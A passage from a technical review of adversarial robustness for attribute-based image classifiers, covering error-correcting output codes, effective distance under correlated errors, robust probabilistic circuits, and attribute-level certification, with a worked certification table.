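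For adversarial training, Chen and Zhao attacked a randomly chosen attribute and trained the networks to label all the attributes correctly anyway. Attacks on one road-sign attribute then did much less damage to the others, and both NPC and RNPC beat the other models at every perturbation size. Chen and Zhao describe this training only for NPC and RNPC, so the comparison does not show how the other models would perform with it.

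They also suggest increasing d by repeating an attribute in the labels. This raises the nominal distance, but a copy of the colour network fails whenever the original does, and even a separately trained one may respond to the same perturbation. An earlier paper, *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2023), addresses this by generating random codes of 16 to 64 positions and requiring a minimum distance between the classifiers' tasks as well as between the codewords, so that no two classifiers learn nearly the same distinction.

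Kumoi, Yagi and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliability Function of Error-Correcting Output Codes with Noisy Binary Classifiers*, show how much shared errors can weaken a code. They study random errors in the classifiers' log-odds, not attacks. If the errors are independent, the extra error caused by noise falls exponentially as the code's distance d grows. If some of the noise is tied to a class and affects every classifier that has to recognise that class, the code behaves as if it had a smaller "effective distance", which is capped however long the code is. In one of their settings, a distance of 6 gives an effective distance of 5, a distance of 44 gives only 8.8, and no distance gives more than 10.

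Their measurements are consistent with this. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, they compared two codes on subsets of 8 to 12 classes. One code had 2.5 to 4.5 times the distance of the other, but its error rate was 0.2 percentage points higher. When they estimated the effective distances in a related test, the longer code's average was at most 4% larger. An attacker chooses the perturbation deliberately, so errors under attack may be even more closely linked.

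### Robust circuits and code-based certificates in 2026

*PeTeR* (Ciotinga, Dai and Choi, 2026) adjusts a trained probabilistic circuit to perform well on the worst distribution within a set distance of the one it learned, without using any training data. On a dataset with 16 yes-or-no variables, an attack that changed one variable per example lowered the original circuit's average log-likelihood from −6.09 to −11.26. The adjusted circuit scored −9.31 on the same altered data and −6.79 on clean data, slightly worse than the original's clean score. This could help an NPC whose circuit learned from unrepresentative attribute labels, but it does not stop an attack on the attribute networks, and it gives no certificate for a perturbed image.

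Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, certify predictions against changes in attributes. They use an image generator with adjustable attributes and a version of randomized smoothing that flips attributes at random instead of adding Gaussian noise, which lets them prove how many flips leave the prediction unchanged. The certificate covers changes to the generator's attributes, not to the pixels of a photograph. On bird images, a concept bottleneck model had certified radii similar to or smaller than those of an ordinary network. Adding attributes did not consistently help. Under large random changes, the bottleneck model was slightly more stable than the ordinary network with 27 attributes but slightly less stable with 36. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that redundant attributes can compensate for errors, while correlated ones may add instability.

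As of December 2026, no known published certificate combines a code's distance with sensor intervals for this kind of pipeline, although a simple one is possible. Suppose d = 5 and the pipeline chooses the listed combination nearest to the networks' five answers. If at least three networks have certificates for their correct values, at most two can be wrong, so the class is certified whatever the other networks output.

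The benefit depends on how often each network has a certificate, and on whether the certificates fail on the same images.

| Images on which each network has a correct certificate | Class certified, failures independent | Class certified, failures on the same images |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 90% |
| 80% | 94% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% | 40% |
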